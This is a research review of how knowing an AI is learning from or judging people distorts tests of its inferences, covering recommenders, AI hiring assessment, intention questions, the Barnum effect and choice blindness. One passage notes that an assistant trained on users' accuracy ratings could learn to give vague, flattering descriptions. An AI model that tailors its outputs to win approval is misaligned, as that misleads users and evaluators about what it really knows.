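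People who thought the algorithm was tracking their ratings liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it was tracking their listening time. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds than those who didn't. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information about their taste.

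Participants may just have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because participants also changed behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. For example, people who were told about listening time gave three fewer ratings than those who were told nothing. If participants were adapting to get better recommendations, what they were told about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. Participants may have brought habits from services like Spotify, or some may have taken the instructions as a hint about how to behave.

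If people choose differently when they are training an AI, testing it on those choices can make it look more or less accurate than it is, depending on where its training data came from. Suppose an AI learns to predict responses in the ultimatum game from people who know they are training it, and a tester checks its predictions against more choices by the same people. The AI would probably do well because both sets of data contain the same distortion. The choices might even be unusually easy to predict, since people who were training the AI responded more strongly to the size of the offer. But the AI would predict too many rejections when people played normally. If it had learned from normal play instead, testing it on people who were trying to teach it would make it look less accurate than it is.

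Teaching also makes it harder to say what counts as a correct inference. After the music experiment, one participant admitted giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. A system that inferred the participant disliked the song would be right, but a tester who judged it by the thumbs-up would mark it wrong.

Some people deliberately give a system false signals to confuse it. Another participant described clicking "like" on videos they disliked, clicking "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, and leaving videos playing in an empty room, so that YouTube would not "pigeonhole" them. This would lower a recommender's measured accuracy, even if the person's real tastes were simple and stable.

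### Making a good impression

People can also change their behaviour to influence what a system concludes about them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, most of them involving applications for jobs, college places or a research pool, with 13,342 participants in total. Participants described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI, rather than a human, would assess them, apparently because they believed an AI would value analytical qualities more.

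In one study, people rated how analytical their approach to tasks was on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 among people who were told nothing about an assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI assessor. The first group is an imperfect baseline, since people can flatter themselves without an audience, but the comparison suggests that expecting any assessor changes people's answers and that expecting an AI changes them more.

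These differences are small, but they can matter when a decision depends on a cutoff. Goergen and colleagues considered an employer who wants candidates with a score above 6. In their data, 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did.

The direction of the change depends on what people think the system values. In one experiment, participants wrote down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and the difference between how people presented themselves to AI and human assessors disappeared. In another, participants who were asked why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human assessor. Telling people that an AI would do the early assessment and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

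These results are a particular problem for tests that check inferences against people's descriptions of themselves. Suppose an assistant correctly infers that Ana answers invitations on instinct. If she thinks an AI is judging her, she may say she weighs each one logically, and the tester will count the inference as a mistake. An assistant that called everybody analytical would score better because of the same distortion. More generally, this kind of self-presentation favours systems whose inferences match the traits users think an AI will rate highly.

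People may also avoid leaving evidence at all. Some participants in the music experiment said they used private browsing for searches they found embarrassing or did not want to affect their recommendations. A system tested only on the remaining searches could be very accurate about what people are willing to show it, but its makers would not learn how accurate it is about anything else.

### Does reactivity fade in everyday use?

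People probably react less strongly outside experiments. In the two-box task, people's earnings depended heavily on the prediction, and in the ultimatum game, people got a reminder every round that an AI was learning from them. The music sessions lasted five minutes each, so the description of the algorithm was still fresh in people's minds. By contrast, someone who has used a calendar assistant for a year may go for days without thinking about what it records.

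But everyday users do not entirely forget that a system is learning from them. When Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them, about 47% described clearly doing so. This figure is rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share in this category had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

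People's awareness that a system is learning from them probably comes and goes. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They distinguish actions that people take to influence their recommendations from the same kinds of action taken without that aim. Users mostly acted without thinking of the algorithm when they were just consuming content, and sent it deliberate signals when they wanted more variety or more relevant posts. The log would therefore look the same whether someone swiped quickly past a cat video because they were bored with cats or because they liked cats but wanted to see something else for a while.

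People can also react to a system that nobody has told them about. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based assessment. The company had not said whether a human or an algorithm would assess them, but most suspected it was largely an algorithm. Applicants who suspected this more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, although the correlation was weak (0.12). In a field test on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 applicants for a real event-planning job rated how analytical they were on a 7-point scale. The average was 4.41 when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 when it mentioned a human. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, but the result suggests that the effect is not confined to paid survey participants.

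Naito and Shirado's fourth study gives some evidence about whether the effect of predictions fades with repetition. They had 201 people play the two-box game five times and showed them the AI's prediction after each round. The AI always predicted that about half of the participants would take both boxes and that the rest would take only one. Although the predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the fifth. Nearly all of the improvement came from the group predicted to take both boxes, where the share taking only one fell to 30.6%. In the other group, that share stayed at about half.

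Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the people whose one-boxing declined had found Box B empty in every round, which gave them a good reason to start taking the certain dollar. Under the random framing in the second study, 85% of people had also taken both boxes. So the predictions may have become more accurate partly because the AI was losing its influence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no random group and because participants saw each prediction before the next round, which mixed the effect of seeing predictions with the effect of knowing they were being predicted.

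Even if the AI was losing its influence, it still had some in the fifth round, when one-boxing was twice as common among these participants as in the second study's random groups. However, the people in those groups had made only one choice.

Other reactions can continue after their cause is gone. In the 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited people to play the ultimatum game again and told them that the AI would no longer learn from their responses. Those who had previously trained an AI kept their changed behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a new habit. People seem to drop changes in self-presentation more easily. When Goergen and colleagues had the same people describe themselves to an AI and to a human, at least four days apart, the average was 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human, and the order made no significant difference.

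Habits like the one in the ultimatum game could mislead a tester who turns off the assistant's learning for a week and tells Ana. If she is used to declining Thursday meetings to teach the assistant, she may keep declining them, and the tester would wrongly conclude that she had never reacted to the learning. Waiting for her choices to stabilize would not help, because habitual choices also look stable. To detect the habit, the tester would need to compare her with similar people who never knew that the assistant was learning from them, and learning from people without their knowledge raises the question of consent.

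## Does asking people what they intend change what they do?

Asking Ana is the simplest way to find out whether she declined a meeting because she was busy or because she wanted to teach the assistant. But suppose a tester asks her on Monday, "Do you intend to go on Thursday?", and later checks the assistant's prediction against what she did. Whether Ana already had an intention or formed one because of the question, she has told the tester her plans before replying to the organiser, and that could affect her reply.

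Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by asking people what they intend the *question-behaviour effect*. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, Morwitz et al. (1993) found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it. People with little intention to buy became less likely to do so when asked repeatedly. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product. An assistant that asked Ana about every invitation might therefore put her off meetings she was lukewarm about, though perhaps not a weekly meeting she knows well.

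### How large is the effect?

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests involving 54,985 participants. Each test compared people who had stated an intention or predicted their own behaviour with people who had not. In one study it describes, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Most effects were much smaller, and the average was *d* = 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30), where *d* is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation.

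This average is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish a test that finds nothing. When Wood and colleagues estimated how many such tests were missing and corrected for them, *d* fell to 0.15. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, explain that the problem is likely to be common here because researchers often add these questions to a larger study of something else and don't mention them if they make no difference.

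The commentary compares the 2015 analysis by Wood and colleagues with an earlier review by Rodrigues and others. The review covered 33 randomised studies of health behaviour and found an average effect of 0.09, while Wood and colleagues found 0.29 for health behaviour. Wood and colleagues included studies without random assignment and put some behaviours, such as giving blood, in a separate "prosocial" category. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their own studies in a similar way, their figure for health rose to 0.14, so the sorting explains only part of the gap.

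A standard formula converts *d* into percentages for a yes-or-no choice. The table assumes that half of people would do something, such as accept an invitation, if nobody asked them about it.

| Estimate | *d* | Share who do it after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | 61% |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for missing tests | 0.15 | 57% |
| Wood and colleagues, laboratory tests | 0.38 | 67% |
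| Wood and colleagues, field tests | 0.17 | 58% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, randomised health studies | 0.09 | 54% |

The lower figures are more believable, and even they may be too high. Only one study in the earlier review was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan in advance, and it found no effect. Two large later trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, also found no effect. However, both trials tested questions about anticipated regret, in which people are asked how much they would regret not acting. Wood and colleagues had found an average effect of just 0.08 in studies with such questions, possibly because people find them manipulative. The two trials are therefore weaker evidence about a plain question like "Do you intend to go?"

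The average effect may also be a poor guide to how people answer calendar invitations, because it comes from studies of things like blood donation, flossing and chocolate bars. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviour that was very easy or socially desirable, and no reliable effect for risky behaviour. Accepting an invitation takes one tap and usually pleases the organiser, so asking Ana what she intends might push her towards accepting more strongly than the average suggests. But the effect was much smaller outside student samples (0.12, compared with 0.31 for students). It also faded with time, although the influence of time was hard to separate from that of setting, because 91% of the laboratory tests measured behaviour immediately and only 4% of the field tests did.

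There is no good evidence yet that asking people what they intend to do changes their behavior less than asking what they will do. Questions like "Will you go?" had an average effect of 0.29, while questions like "Do you intend to go?" averaged 0.12, which was not significantly different from zero. But the difference between the two averages was not significant either, and all the studies that asked only about intentions took place in the field, where effects were smaller anyway.

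Psychologists don't know why the effect occurs, which makes it harder to predict which questions will cause trouble. One explanation is that a question brings people's existing attitudes to mind, so they are more likely to act on them. Another is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable when they notice that their behaviour falls short of their standards, and can relieve the discomfort by behaving better. A third is that people imagine the behaviour in order to answer, and later find it easier or more natural to do. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations, but their tests were indirect. To test for dissonance, for example, team members rated how uncomfortable they thought participants in each study would have felt.

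Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, tried to increase dissonance directly. They analysed 1,534 people randomly assigned to three groups. One group answered 102 questions about health behaviours such as flossing and snacking, a second answered the same questions after reading a message urging them to "Make the healthy choice!", and a third answered questions about shopping. Four weeks later, the group that had read the message reported significantly healthier behaviour than the shopping group. The group that had only answered the health questions reported slightly more healthy habits than the shopping group, but the difference, about an eighth of a standard deviation, was not significant. The message may have worked simply as advice. Nobody read it without also answering the health questions, so we cannot tell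 from this experiment whether dissonance made the questions more effective.

### When the question makes the prediction come true

A question can distort a test of the assistant even if it has no effect on average behaviour. Suppose that half of 1,000 users lean towards accepting an invitation and half towards declining, and that the assistant correctly infers which way 80% of each half are leaning. If nobody asks them anything, 70% of users act on their leaning, because the rest forget, get distracted or change their minds. The assistant's silent accuracy is then

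$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%.$$

The second term covers users whom the assistant misread but who then acted against their own leaning. Now suppose that stating an intention makes people stick to it, so that 85% act on their leaning. The silent accuracy becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 71\%.$$

The question has added nine points to the assistant's score, but the assistant is no better at inferring what users intend. Half of the users decline in each case, so a researcher who looked only at how many people declined would conclude that the question had no effect.

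Feldman and Lynch described the idea behind this example in 1988 and called it *self-generated validity*. People may have no intention until a survey asks for one, and the answer they come up with can then guide what they do. The answer therefore predicts their behavior well partly because the survey asked for it. Consistent with this, Morwitz et al. found that repeated questions made reluctant buyers even less likely to buy. Wood and colleagues also cite studies in which questions made people with negative attitudes less likely to do something. When a sample contains both enthusiasts and reluctant people, these changes can partly cancel out, so a small average effect on behavior does not guarantee a small effect on predictive accuracy.

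Self-generated validity also weakens a common argument for using stated intentions as a criterion, that they predict behaviour well. The evidence comes from people who have stated their intentions, and the relationship may not hold for people who haven't. Asking can also make the assistant look less accurate, because if the question persuades people to attend when they were going to decline, the assistant's correct inferences about their intentions will become wrong predictions of what they do.

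### Comparing an asked group with an unasked group

The most direct remedy is to ask a random half of the users what they intend and not ask the other half. The assistant makes predictions for all users without showing them the predictions, and the tester compares how often each group declines and how often the predictions for each group are right. In the example above, only the comparison of prediction accuracy would reveal the problem.

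To show whether asking people about a behavior changes it, a study needs a comparison group that isn't asked about the behavior at all, which is hard to arrange. Godin, Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, gave one group of overweight adults a 47-item questionnaire about exercise, covering their intentions, attitudes and expected regrets. The other group got a questionnaire about fruit and vegetables, so that both received similar attention. Three months later, the exercise group reported somewhat more exercise, averaging 5.23 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.90 (*d* = 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.41). But at the start of the study, an interviewer had asked both groups how often they did each of 63 sports, household chores and other activities. The comparison therefore measures only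 the added effect of the questionnaire about exercise, and would miss any increase in activity that the interview caused in both groups.

Small effects also take large groups to detect. A tester would need about 2,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 54%. The comparison measures only how much asking changes behaviour, so the tester still wouldn't know what the people who weren't asked had intended.

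A more complicated problem arises when the tester also wants to know how the assistant influences people. Suppose the tester asks everyone on Monday what they intend, gives half of them a ready-made refusal, and counts how many decline. The question may make people more responsive to the draft, for example because they have already admitted to themselves that they would rather not go. The *Solomon four-group design*, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, separates the two influences by including every combination of question and draft. The tester assigns users to the four groups at random. With invented results, it might look like this:

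| Group | Question on Monday | Draft refusal | Share who decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 68% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 44% |
| 3 | No | Yes | 60% |
| 4 | No | No | 40% |

Group 4 gets neither the question nor the draft. Compared with group 4, the share of people who decline is 4 points higher in group 2, which gets only the question, and 20 points higher in group 3, which gets only the draft. If the two effects simply added up, 64% of group 1, which gets both, would decline. In fact 68% do, so the question increases the draft's effect by 4 points. A tester who ran only groups 1 and 2 would conclude that the draft adds 24 points, but ordinary users aren't asked a question first, so for them it adds 20, as in groups 3 and 4.

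The tester can also compare the intentions that groups 1 and 2 stated with what the assistant had silently inferred, and use the other two groups to check whether stating an intention changed what people did. The drawback is that reliably detecting that extra 4 points would take about 4,600 people in each group. Rodrigues and colleagues mention only one preregistered trial, on alcohol misuse among university students, which used a three-group version of the design.

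### Asking after the choice

Even if the tester waits to question Ana until she has replied to the organiser, the question can still influence her reply if she expects it. Knowing on Monday that she will have to explain herself on Thursday could affect her as much as being asked on Monday. The tester could get her consent to occasional questions in advance, then ask about a few randomly chosen decisions without warning.

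Even then, if Ana explains that she declined because she keeps Thursdays for writing, she may feel obliged to decline next Thursday too. A cautious tester would therefore ask each person about only one decision and would not use that person's later choices to measure silent accuracy.

It is harder to say how far Ana will adjust her account to fit what she did. In a standard experiment called the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically goes up and the rejected item's goes down. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that people change their preferences to justify their choices. But Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change, as Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice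 Paradigm*.

Suppose Ana has to choose between two meetings at the same time. Her true liking is 8 out of 10 for the budget meeting and 6 for the design review, but her ratings vary by a point or so with her mood. On Monday she rates both at 7. On Tuesday she chooses the budget meeting. On Wednesday she rates them again, most likely near 8 and 6. The gap appears after her choice because Monday's ratings were inaccurate. She already preferred the budget meeting, but a tester who saw only the ratings and the choice might accuse her of rationalising.

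Izuma and Murayama confirmed this with a computer simulation in which preferences never changed. The simulated participants still gave higher ratings the second time to the items they had chosen. Difficult choices also led to larger shifts than easy ones, a pattern psychologists had attributed to dissonance. An easy choice, between two items with very different ratings, adds little to what the ratings have already shown.

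Researchers can measure this artefact by having some people give both ratings before they choose. The choice cannot have caused any change between those ratings, so researchers can subtract that change from the one they find when the choice comes between the ratings. Another method is to prevent the choice from reflecting preferences. In one experiment, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only nonsense strings of letters. Their liking for the destinations they believed they had chosen later increased, but no such change occurred when a computer made the choice.

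Izuma and Murayama found an average effect of *d* = 0.26 across four studies that dealt with the artefact properly, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of 18 studies. Four studies are not many, and several of the results were weak. Still, making a choice probably changes preferences a little, so the tester should expect some distortion in Ana's account of why she declined, but should not treat every difference between her Monday and Wednesday answers as evidence of distortion.

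### An assistant that begins by asking

Some assistants ask about intentions as part of how they work. The assistant in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* asks users at the start of each session what they intend to do, follows up with clarifying questions, and sends a notification when the screen suggests they have drifted. In a three-week trial, 22 students and job seekers used this assistant, a simpler program, and a program that only logged their activity, for one week each in random order. The simpler program asked for an intention, kept it visible on the screen, and repeated it every 25 minutes.

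Participants rated their concentration at 2.90 out of 5 after the logging week, 3.34 after the week with the simpler program and 3.74 after the week with the full assistant. The researchers suggest that entering an intention and being reminded of it is enough to improve focus. The evidence is thin, because the confidence interval for the difference between the logging week and the simpler program's week runs from −0.05 to 0.92. The simpler program also combined asking with reminding, so even a clear difference would not show that asking had caused it. Rodrigues and colleagues raise the same problem about health questionnaires and want researchers to compare them with ordinary reminders.

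The interviews are better evidence that asking mattered. Seventeen of the 22 participants said that typing in an intention had helped them during the week they used the simpler program. One said that entering a goal "feels like definitively deciding what I am going to do right now". Another had typed only that they would draft an application to an ethics board. When the assistant asked which part, they chose the section about the purpose of the research. An evaluator who later saw them writing that section could not conclude that the assistant had uncovered an existing intention, because the participant may not have had such a specific plan before being asked.

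The same difficulty affects the assistant's accuracy score. The researchers tested it on recordings of their own computer use, mixed so that some of the activity did not match the stated aim. Without user feedback, it classified 80.5% of moments correctly when it knew only the initial aim, and 87.1% when it also had the answers to its clarifying questions. But the people who made the recordings had answered such questions before every task, including the tasks in the 80.5% test, and this may have kept them closer to their plans. Neither figure measures how accurate the assistant would be for someone who started working without answering questions first.

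The trial could not fill that gap because the researchers measured time off task by comparing the screen with a stated intention, and participants stated none in the logging week. The researchers could have asked people at the end of a few random sessions what they had meant to do, though people who had spent the session on YouTube might then say they had been taking a break. In the other two weeks, participants ended each session by rating how well they had kept to their intention. Those ratings correlated only weakly (−0.20) with the time that the language model classified as off task, and the trial cannot show whether the ratings or the model's classifications were more accurate. Adding a week in which people typed an intention and never saw it again would at least separate the effect of asking from the effect of reminding.

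## Does a user's agreement show that an inference is right?

Developers often check an assistant's inferences by showing them to the user. Suppose Ana's assistant displays "You keep Thursday afternoons free for writing" above two buttons, "correct" and "incorrect". Unlike a question about her plans, this display supplies the answer, so Ana only has to agree. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) used this method with 18 people, who gave 215 ratings of inferences that a language model had made about them.

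Shaikh and colleagues used ratings like these to test their general user model. Eighteen people exported the last 200 emails from their main inboxes, and the system worked through the emails in order. Each person then marked 30 of the resulting statements as accurate or inaccurate. Ten came from the full system, ten from a version that could revise its recent statements but not search its older ones, and ten from a version that wrote statements from one email at a time and never revised them.

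Participants accepted 76.15% of the full system's statements, compared with 73.28% and 74.41% for two versions with much of the system removed. None of these differences was significant. Shaikh and colleagues had foreseen that a system can be accurate by stating the obvious, such as that the user is using a computer, so they also had participants compare the versions' statements side by side. The full system won 62% of its comparisons, and the others won 46% and 42%. Participants evidently noticed a difference that did not show up in the accuracy ratings, though they may have preferred some statements because they were interesting rather than because they were true.

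To test the confidence level that the system gives each statement, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the system's confidence in statement *i*, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the user accepted it and 0 if not. A statement with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if the user accepts it and 0.81 if the user rejects it. Lower scores are better, and a system that assigned 50% confidence to every statement would score 0.25.

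The full system had a Brier score of 0.17, far better than the 0.36 of the version that couldn't search. Participants accepted every statement that it gave the highest confidence. But a system that gave every statement 76% confidence would have scored 0.18, so varying the confidence levels added little. In a second study, five people ran the system on their own computers for five days. They accepted 79% of the statements they judged, yet the Brier score was 0.28, worse than always saying 50%. Shaikh and colleagues call these results calibrated and attribute the error to underconfidence. The underconfidence must have been severe, because giving every statement 45% confidence would have produced the same score.

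The Brier score also depends on users rating the statements correctly. If a user agrees with a false statement, the system gets credit for being confident about it. One participant in the email study complained about a false statement with "a decently high confidence rating", so at least one person had seen the confidence levels. Others may have deferred to a high number, which would make the system look better calibrated than it is.

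Motives are harder to check than facts. Zhao and colleagues had nine people record their screens for at least four days. The participants then rated motives inferred by the researchers' own system and more factual statements from the general user model, on scales from −3 to +3. Over 174 ratings, the motives averaged 1.30 for accuracy and the factual statements averaged 1.72, but the difference was not quite significant. For depth, meaning whether a statement revealed something important about who the person was, the motives averaged 1.17 and the factual statements −0.37.

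Several people in a second group of 12 found the inferred motives revealing. One compared reading them to "looking at a mirror and finally understanding". Zhao and colleagues count it as a strength that the system can tell users things they hadn't realised, but this makes the users' agreement weaker evidence. Ana can check the name of her employer against what she knows, but when the assistant names a motive she has never noticed, she can only ask herself whether the explanation seems to fit. Explanations can seem to fit even when they have nothing to do with the person.

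### Statements that fit almost anybody

The classic demonstration is an experiment Forer ran on his introductory psychology class, reported in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Thirty-nine students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all the same, but Forer had seated the students two places apart, so nobody noticed. Most of the sketch's 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

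On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true, or 78%. All but one of them accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. All but one gave the questionnaire a 4 or a 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well it revealed personality. Even the student who had accepted just five statements gave it a 4.

Forer's 78% is close to the 76% acceptance rate that Shaikh and colleagues found. Some of their system's statements were more specific than a horoscope's, such as those naming people's occupations and employers, and the researchers deliberately had participants judge some low-confidence guesses. But the 76% rate cannot show how much the system had learned about each person, because some statements that participants accepted would suit many people, such as that the user "values their privacy" or knows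 that investors can lose money.

People tend to accept general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research and found that people accept such descriptions more readily when they are favourable. Most studies also found higher acceptance when the tester said the description was "for you" rather than true of people in general, and a personal assistant's inferences are all presented as "for you" by default.

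Dickson and Kelly reject the idea that people accept these descriptions because they are gullible. Most people are critical of themselves at times, so a student who agrees with that statement is right. The mistake is for the student or the tester to conclude that the questionnaire has detected something individual. People can often make this distinction when asked. In a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene, participants rated general descriptions as less individual but more accurate than profiles based on their real scores on a personality test. A tester who asked only about accuracy would have picked the general descriptions, which contained no information about the person.

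Training an assistant on users' accuracy ratings could also make it worse. Dickson and Kelly note that clients' praise may encourage clinicians to write vague interpretations. An assistant could learn the same habit, because "You sometimes feel torn between commitments" will offend fewer people than "You declined Tuesday's review to avoid Marcus".

People also find made-up predictions convincing when they think an AI produced them. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people answer questions about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. The participants then read predictions about their own future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. The researchers had made up the predictions and randomly assigned each person favourable or unfavourable ones.

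The researchers' statistical model estimated the perceived validity of the AI's favourable predictions at 5.10 out of 7. Favourable predictions from astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and those from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, which would put the AI's at about 3.9, close to the middle of the scale. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's, and more analytical thinkers were not clearly less likely to believe them. However, the predictions concerned the future, so participants could not check them, and some could have come true by luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people will call an unfounded prediction valid than that they will accept one they can see is false.

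Praise from users outside experiments is even weaker evidence. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) studies people on Chinese social media who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. Many of those who take a clear position call it highly accurate. The paper attributes this partly to the Barnum effect and partly to selective reporting, since people are more eager to post about a surprisingly accurate reading than an unremarkable wrong one.

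### Defending a choice they never made

Forer's students were judging broad claims about their characters, but experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that people often also accept a false statement about a choice they made a few seconds earlier. In the first of these experiments, in 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. Most people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing that face.

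Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated this on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, each of whom saw five swaps among 20 choices (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). The participants' explanations showed that they had noticed only 27 of the 160 swaps, or 16.9%. When the experimenters later asked whether there had been any problems with the task, many more people mentioned the swaps, bringing the total who had done so to 24 of the 32. Some of them may have been guessing, but others may have noticed at the time and said nothing. A person's failure to object is therefore an unreliable sign of agreement, even when they write an explanation that supports the error.

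Participants rated all the faces separately about six minutes after choosing. For pairs where they had not explained a choice, they rated the face they had chosen 0.68 standard deviations above the other. The gap was 0.38 after they had explained a swapped choice and 0.91 after they had explained their real one. So preferences moved towards whichever face people believed they had picked, and a correct display strengthened an existing preference. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three gaps were nearly equal, at 0.54 to 0.58.

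In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023) made objecting easier by giving 80 people a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face". People still accepted 77% of plain swaps, in which they were shown the face they had not chosen. In another condition, the experimenters made the mouse cursor veer towards the unwanted face, then showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face 59% of the time, and those who did were less likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. Later choices did not change significantly after plain swaps, although Vogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a change lasted at least a week.

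An assistant could run into both problems. Ana might accept a wrong account of why she declined a meeting because it looks like a record of what she did. She might also reject a correct account because the assistant reached it in a way that felt wrong, perhaps by reading a private message. But choosing between strangers' faces matters little to most people, and Taya and colleagues found that once people had caught one swap, they were more likely to catch others when they had been surer of their choice. Ana would probably notice if her assistant claimed she had accepted a meeting she had been dreading for a week.

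### When the label changes the person

The face experiments suggest that user ratings may have a second fault. Users can agree with a false inference, but showing them an inference can also make it true.

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports evidence of this in advertising. When people realise that an advertiser has chosen an ad because of their online behaviour, they can read the ad as a description of themselves. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw an ad for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". All the students saw the same ad, but only some were told that their browsing had triggered it. Those students were more likely than the others to say that the ad implied they had sophisticated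 tastes in food, and to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students who were told that the ad was based on their age and gender showed no such increase in interest.

The effect can spread beyond the advertised product. In another experiment, people who thought they had been shown an ad for an environmentally friendly product because of their browsing were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* compares this to an older finding that people who have given to charity are more likely to give again if somebody calls them charitable. An assistant that tells Ana "You are protective of your writing time" labels her much more directly than a restaurant ad would.

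Summers and colleagues found that the label has to be plausible to have an effect. Ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. Stating an absurd inference is therefore unlikely to make it true. The distortion occurs with plausible inferences, where a tester is least likely to suspect it. If Ana keeps about half of her Thursday afternoons free, the assistant's statement exaggerates her habit, but she could easily start to match it, and after a few weeks her calendar would support it.

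It is less clear whether AI predictions about individuals are self-fulfilling. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) proposed an experiment to test this with made-up predictions about people's investing, but did not run it.

The two faults call for different checks. Suppose 100 users see the statement about free Thursday afternoons when it is true of 50 of them. Eighty agree with it, and a month later it is true of 60. Checking their calendars that month would show that at least 20 people had agreed with a statement that did not describe them. It would not show that the statement had changed anyone, because the calendars of people who had changed would now match it. To detect that change, the tester would need a similar group who never saw the statement, of whom perhaps 50% would still be keeping Thursday afternoons free.

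### Mixing in other people's inferences

Forer argued that a personality test should have to produce predictions that differ between clients. A tester can apply this idea by mixing the assistant's inferences about Ana with decoys, which are its inferences about other users. If she accepts the decoys as often as the inferences about her, her agreement doesn't show how well those inferences fit her. The cut-down systems in the email study could not supply such decoys, because they had read the same person's emails as the full system.

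The gap between the two rates is informative but does not give the assistant's accuracy. Let *t* be the share of the assistant's own inferences that are true of the user, and *u* the share of decoys that happen to be true of the user as well. Suppose people accept every true statement and a share *f* of false ones. They then accept *t* + (1 − *t*)*f* of their own inferences and *u* + (1 − *u*)*f* of the decoys, so the gap is

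$$(t-u)(1-f).$$

Suppose people accept 76% of the assistant's inferences about them and 60% of the decoys. If they never accept a false statement, the assistant is right 76% of the time and 60% of the decoys happen to fit. If none of the decoys fit, people accept 60% of false statements and the assistant is right only 40% of the time. Both explanations are consistent with the same 16-point gap. Asking people whether each statement would also fit most of their colleagues, as in Harris and Greene's work, would help show which explanation is closer to the truth.

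The result also depends on whose inferences the tester uses as decoys. A doctoral student will easily spot a decoy about a retired farmer or one that names the wrong employer. Decoys from another student in the same department are harder to spot and make a more useful test, but more of them will be true of the user, and they may reveal something private about the other student. Every decoy also shows the user a description inferred about someone else, which the user may come to believe about themselves.

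Comparing against a generic response avoids the privacy problem. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) tested profiles that a model had inferred from 20 people's communications. In each scenario, participants ranked a response based on their inferred profile, one based on their own questionnaire answers, and a generic one. For the profile-based response to rank above the generic one, the profile would have to contain something useful about the person, but a few good details could be enough even if the profile was wrong about much else.

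### Making the user choose between alternatives

With a forced choice, Ana sees two or more inferences and has to pick the one that describes her best. She can no longer say yes to everything, and the tester knows how often she would be right by guessing. *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024) used this method with 23 middle-school-age learners, who had to pick between their own profile and its opposite. Fourteen (61%) picked their own, which is not significantly better than chance. In a group this small, 17 would have had to pick correctly for the result to be significant.

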